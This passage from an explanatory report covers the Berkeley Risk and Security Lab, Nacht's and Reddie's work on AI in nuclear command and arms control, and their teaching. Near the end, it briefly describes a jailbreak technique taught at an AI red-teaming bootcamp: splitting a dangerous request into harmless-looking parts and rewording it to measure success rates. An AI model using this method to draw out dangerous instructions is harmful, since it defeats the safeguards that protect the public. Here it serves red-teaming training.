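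Neither measure helps if people ignore correct information. Shoker and colleagues gave the example of Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. A hotline to Tehran might have helped, but the Americans also failed to use correct information they already had. According to Shoker and colleagues, the Aegis combat system on the *Vincennes* first identified the plane as military. The commander of a nearby American ship correctly judged that it was civilian but trusted Aegis more than himself and did not pass on his view. Aegis later corrected its identification, but the crew of the *Vincennes* kept to the first one.

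### Nuclear command and the United Nations

False alarms are also a central risk of using AI in NC3. Founders Pledge credited the State Department project on this use of AI to scholars affiliated with the lab. The project probably led to *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a report by Alexa Wehsener, Reddie, Leah Walker and Philip Reiner that the Institute for Security and Technology published. Nacht was not a co-author.

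Shoker and colleagues cited that report when discussing the idea that allies and even adversaries might develop basic safety tests for military AI together. The United States, for example, is safer if Russian warning systems work properly, because a false alarm in Moscow could lead to a real attack on American cities. States could share a testing method without sharing their results, since the results would reveal weaknesses. But each state would then have to trust the others to run the tests and act on what they found.

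Governments have so far agreed on something simpler. The American and Chinese presidents have jointly promised that people will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* recounts. The November 2024 pledge concerns who makes the final decision, so it would not prevent the false alarm described above, in which people make every decision but rely on a mistaken AI summary.

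Reddie had expected an agreement of roughly this kind. He told Wired, in comments included in the Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance's 2024 report, that any US-China deal on military AI would probably be symbolic and non-binding. He was still fairly hopeful, because adversaries have often cooperated to reduce shared risks.

The lab held two wargaming sessions at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research in December 2023. The sessions were meant to introduce UN staff and diplomats to new ways of exploring problems, according to the Berkeley institute. They were therefore closer to training than to experiments such as SIGNAL.

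### Export controls, AI assurance and China

Lab members also published two papers on domestic AI policy, both listed in the Berkeley institute's report. *Time to Act* covers the technical and institutional foundations of AI assurance, the work of showing that an AI system is safe and does what its developers claim. *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* covers legal limits on selling AI technology abroad.

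Assurance would make the system cards discussed at the workshop more believable, because someone other than the developer could check them. Export controls are harder to reconcile with confidence-building, since they are meant to keep technology from a rival whose cooperation confidence-building requires. Shoker and colleagues noted that the United States had concentrated on computer chips, which are easier to control than software. They thought this would probably not be enough to prevent misuse, because developers keep finding more efficient methods and anyone can download open models. Export controls also do not affect what a state does with technology it already has.

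The lab returned to relations with China in October 2025, when it announced a project with the Future of Life Institute to map the paths that American and Chinese AI development might take and the risks of escalation (Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, 2025). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, and Davis and Nacht had discussed two of its open letters in 2018. A hotline may fail unless both sides agree on what is dangerous, a problem that the OpenAI workshop left open and that a credible map could address. To be useful in Beijing as well as Washington, however, the map would need to draw on Chinese evidence and convince readers who do not share the institute's concerns.

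The lab has also addressed the cyber risks that the workshop set aside. In the same month it published an article arguing that AI was making common cybercrimes faster, cheaper and easier, and so increasing the number of attacks. In 2026 Reddie used the lab's podcast, the *BRSL Weekly Brief*, to analyse a report by Anthropic on a year of cyber threats. Sarah Shoker, who led the writing of the workshop proceedings while at OpenAI, was by then a senior research scholar at the lab. In the episode *AI News Roundup*, she discussed Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models in military settings, and Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos.

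## Teaching and mentoring students and young researchers

Nacht and Reddie certainly worked together, and their history suggests a mentor and his student, but there is little evidence that Nacht supervised Reddie. Reddie was a doctoral candidate in political science when Nacht led the Project on Nuclear Gaming, and he later founded a lab with Nacht as one of its intended directors.

### Nacht and Reddie

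The clearest link between Reddie and Nacht from those years is the 2018 article in *Science*, which lists Reddie as first author and Nacht as fifth. A graduate student listed first has usually done much of the writing. A senior co-author may have given anything from one round of comments to months of advice, and the order of the names does not show how much Nacht gave.

A dissertation can be better evidence, because a committee of professors has to approve it. Reddie's dissertation, *Governing Insecurity*, examines why agreements to limit military technology differ so much in design, and why states comply with some better than others. He built a dataset of arms control agreements and used it to study how compliance varies with the type of agreement, its membership, its verification arrangements, and whether it has a sunset provision, which ends it on a set date.

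It is not established that Nacht advised Reddie on the dissertation or sat on the committee, though his years in arms control would have made him a natural adviser for this research. For now, "senior collaborator" describes him better than "mentor".

Other Berkeley scholars have at least as strong a claim to have shaped Reddie's career. As a doctoral candidate, he was deputy director of the Nuclear Policy Working Group, a student research group that Bethany Goldblum had founded, according to Defense One's *Andrew W. Reddie*. He still held the post as a postdoctoral fellow, according to CSIS. Reddie and Goldblum later published SIGNAL's main results together, as well as two commentaries in March 2023, one on wargaming and one on Russia's hypersonic missiles.

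Reddie also wrote an article in Defense One with Vinod Aggarwal, a Berkeley political scientist, arguing that the United States needed an industrial policy for cybersecurity. Industrial policy later became one of the lab's three research areas. As a doctoral candidate, Reddie had ties to five departments and research centres, including Nacht's Goldman School. He probably learned from several senior people, and the public record doesn't show how much he learned from Nacht.

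### The students who built SIGNAL

Nacht's wargaming project gave many other students practical work. Vu reported that the team relied on undergraduates and graduate students from Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department and its School of Information to build the online game. They had a prototype within four months.

Vu wrote that the students created SIGNAL "from scratch", presumably meaning the software, since the game already existed as a board game. This was still demanding, because the code had to enforce every rule, whereas players around a table can notice and correct illegal moves themselves. The software also recorded the moves that the researchers later analysed, so an error such as logging a withdrawn card as a completed attack would have affected the results.

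Jonathan Whetzel of Sandia was the students' named mentor and subject expert. Goldman School graduate students were to help run the games and process the data. Nacht taught at the school and may have recruited or supervised them, but Vu did not credit him with either. On this evidence, Nacht helped create the opportunity and Whetzel did the day-to-day teaching, at least for the programmers.

The 2022 paper on SIGNAL's design lists its authors in largely alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show who guided whom.

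### Nacht's course and textbook

There is much better evidence of Nacht's work as a classroom teacher. *Nuclear security* (Nacht, Frank and Prussin, 2021) is a textbook based on a Berkeley course, and it covers both the physics of nuclear weapons and the politics around them. Michael Frank, a nuclear engineer with a Berkeley doctorate, had spent a decade on nuclear threat assessment and incident response. He and Nacht had both taught the course, according to the author note reproduced by the bookseller AbeBooks.

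Stanley Prussin was a member of Berkeley's nuclear engineering department for almost fifty years and a noted specialist in nuclear forensics, which traces nuclear material to its source. According to the publisher's page for the book by Nacht and colleagues, Prussin helped plan the book and drafted the first technical sections before he died in 2015, so the project was under way at least six years before publication. Judging by their careers, Prussin and Frank probably supplied most of the science and Nacht most of the policy.

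*Nuclear Security* opens with the discovery of fission and then explains half-lives, neutrons, chain reactions, critical mass and enrichment. Later parts cover verification, the spread of nuclear weapons and nuclear forensics. The book ends with current disputes, including the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, nuclear terrorism, Russian and Chinese weapons policy, and American efforts to reassure allies so that they do not build their own weapons.

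The Iran agreement shows why a policy student needs the early chapters. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and weapons designers prefer about 90%. A country with 4% uranium has already done most of the enrichment work for a bomb, though a student might assume it has barely started. The hardest part is removing the large quantity of unwanted uranium-238 at the beginning. To produce a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, a plant has to process roughly 200 kilograms of natural uranium, but less than 30 kilograms of the 4% material. This is why negotiators argued over the size of Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium as well as the level of enrichment.

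New technology does not seem to have been a main theme of the book. The library's summary does not list AI among the closing topics, although a summary that short could easily leave out a passage on it. Nacht had discussed AI with Zachary Davis three years earlier, so he and Frank may simply have thought beginners needed other topics first.

Nacht also taught a course that produced a publication. His biography in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes him as "a professor of the course that organized this publication", but names neither the course nor the publication. "A professor" suggests that several people taught it, as they did the nuclear security course, but many Berkeley courses have more than one teacher, so the two may not be the same course.

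By 2024 Reddie too was teaching a course called "Nuclear Security", according to Santa Rosa Rotary's *Nuclear Risk* (2024), the slides for a talk he gave. He may have taken over Nacht's course. That would be a more concrete inheritance than anything in their joint publications, but the course title is too common to prove that he did.

### A student who wrote with Nacht

Eva Uribe's career provides the best evidence that Nacht did research with students. In a curriculum vitae, Uribe (2026) lists a doctorate in chemistry at Berkeley from 2011 to 2016 and work as a graduate instructor for "Nuclear Security: The Nexus between Policy and Technology" in spring 2014. The course title is so close to the textbook's that the textbook almost certainly came from this course. Uribe led discussion sections, tutored, graded exams and mentored student projects. The class included students with technical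 training and public policy students without it, so part of the job was helping them learn from each other.

That November, Uribe, Nacht and P. Schuster presented a paper on cross-domain deterrence at a conference in San Diego and a seminar at Livermore. Cross-domain deterrence means discouraging one kind of attack by threatening to respond with other means. A government might warn that it would answer a cyber attack on its power grid with economic sanctions or an air strike. Nacht knew the problem firsthand from his Pentagon post. The three studied historical cases from American foreign policy, and Oxford University Press published their work as a book chapter in 2019.

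Uribe then held a nuclear security fellowship at Stanford and spent seven years at Sandia. Uribe ran a project there on deterring cyber attacks and, between 2022 and 2024, led several others that used experimental wargames to study deterrence and alliances. These subjects are close to Nacht's, so it would be easy to present Uribe as one of his successes.

The same curriculum vitae contains good reasons for caution. Uribe had double-majored in chemistry and political science at Yale and had worked on international nuclear inspections at Los Alamos National Laboratory as early as 2008, so the interest in combining science with security policy came before Berkeley. Uribe also had other collaborators at Berkeley, and in June 2014 presented a poster with Goldblum and three others on India's use of thorium as a nuclear fuel. Thorium, which had no evident connection with Nacht, became the main subject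 of Uribe's later research.

Co-writing a chapter with Nacht, a former Assistant Secretary of Defense, is still a valuable start for a young chemist who wants to work on policy, and Nacht may have given advice or references that no public document records. But Uribe might well have reached Sandia without him. The curriculum vitae does not list Nacht as a supervisor, and Uribe's dissertation research, on materials that capture uranium and plutonium, was far from Nacht's field.

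### The Nuclear Policy Working Group

The Nuclear Policy Working Group is about ten years older than the lab. Erika Suzuki, who led it as a student, wrote about it with Goldblum and the nuclear engineer Jasmina Vujic in the Federation of American Scientists' *Building a Foundation for the Future of Nuclear Security*. Berkeley's physical scientists mostly work in the north-east of the campus and its social scientists in the south-west, so undergraduates from the two sides rarely met. The group brought them together each week to discuss joint research and give talks on nuclear topics they chose. Older members and laboratory scientists advised the younger ones on research, internships and jobs.

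Suzuki, Goldblum and Vujic argued that a group like this costs far less than a new degree and can achieve comparable educational aims. Anyone can join, from first-year undergraduates to working professionals, but members are also free to leave, and the three named keeping students as the main difficulty. As evidence of success, they cited a first-year cohort of fifteen, a public panel and several conference presentations. This suggests the group was active but does not show how much its members learned, and all three authors had a stake in it.

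The Nuclear Science and Security Consortium funded the group. Berkeley led the consortium with a $25 million grant from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories and wanted recruits for them and for related work. Founders Pledge had a similar aim when it later paid the Risk and Security Lab to prepare people for government, so the lab took up a kind of training that Berkeley already offered.

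Nacht's one documented tie to the group is its April 2013 panel, where he and Prussin were among the speakers on how nuclear forensics could help combat nuclear terrorism. Goldblum has a much stronger record of organising training. Besides founding the group, she directed the Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp from 2014 to 2024, according to *Bethany Goldblum*, a profile by the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation.

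By the 2023–24 academic year, the group's research had become part of the lab's work on arms control. Its students were writing an encyclopedia of arms control agreements and other risk-reduction measures, the Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance reported. The task suits students because they can divide it into small pieces and check each one against a published text. For New START, a student would need to find which weapons the treaty counted, how each side inspected the other, when the treaty would expire and how a party could withdraw.

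Reddie had studied several of the same features in his dissertation, and the lab was researching how states leave such agreements. The encyclopedia therefore looks more like a continuation of Reddie's research than of anything Nacht is known to have started. No source connects Nacht with it, although his experience of negotiations would have made him useful to the students.

### Red-teaming and a week in Washington

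The lab has also moved into AI safety training. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended $100,000 for a bootcamp on AI red-teaming in summer 2025, led by Reddie. A student there might try to get a model to reveal dangerous instructions by splitting the request into harmless-looking parts, then repeat the attempt with different wording to measure how often it works. Developers need to know this because a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts calls for a different response from one that happens every time.

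The bootcamp was a natural next step after the lab's workshop with OpenAI, where participants had recommended joint red-teaming between countries. Such exercises need people who understand both the models and the security risks, and universities seldom teach the two together. The grant shows who was to lead the course and what it would cost, but not how many people completed it or where they went afterwards. No source shows that Nacht had a part in either the bootcamp or the encyclopedia.

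Better figures exist for a course run by the lab's parent institute. In March 2023 Napolitano took about 20 Berkeley students to Washington, where they visited the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security and spent a day on a crisis simulation at the National War College. Afterwards, 17 of 19 participants applied for jobs at at least one of the agencies they visited, according to the institute.

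That is a high proportion, but students who choose to spend a week with security agencies probably want such jobs already, and not everyone who applies is hired. If more qualified students applied than there were places, the institute could choose among them by lottery and compare the careers of those who went with those who did not. With only about 20 places a year, it would have to combine several years of results to get a large enough sample, just as SIGNAL needed hundreds of games. Founders Pledge would need a similar comparison to know whether the lab was putting people into government who would not have gone there anyway.
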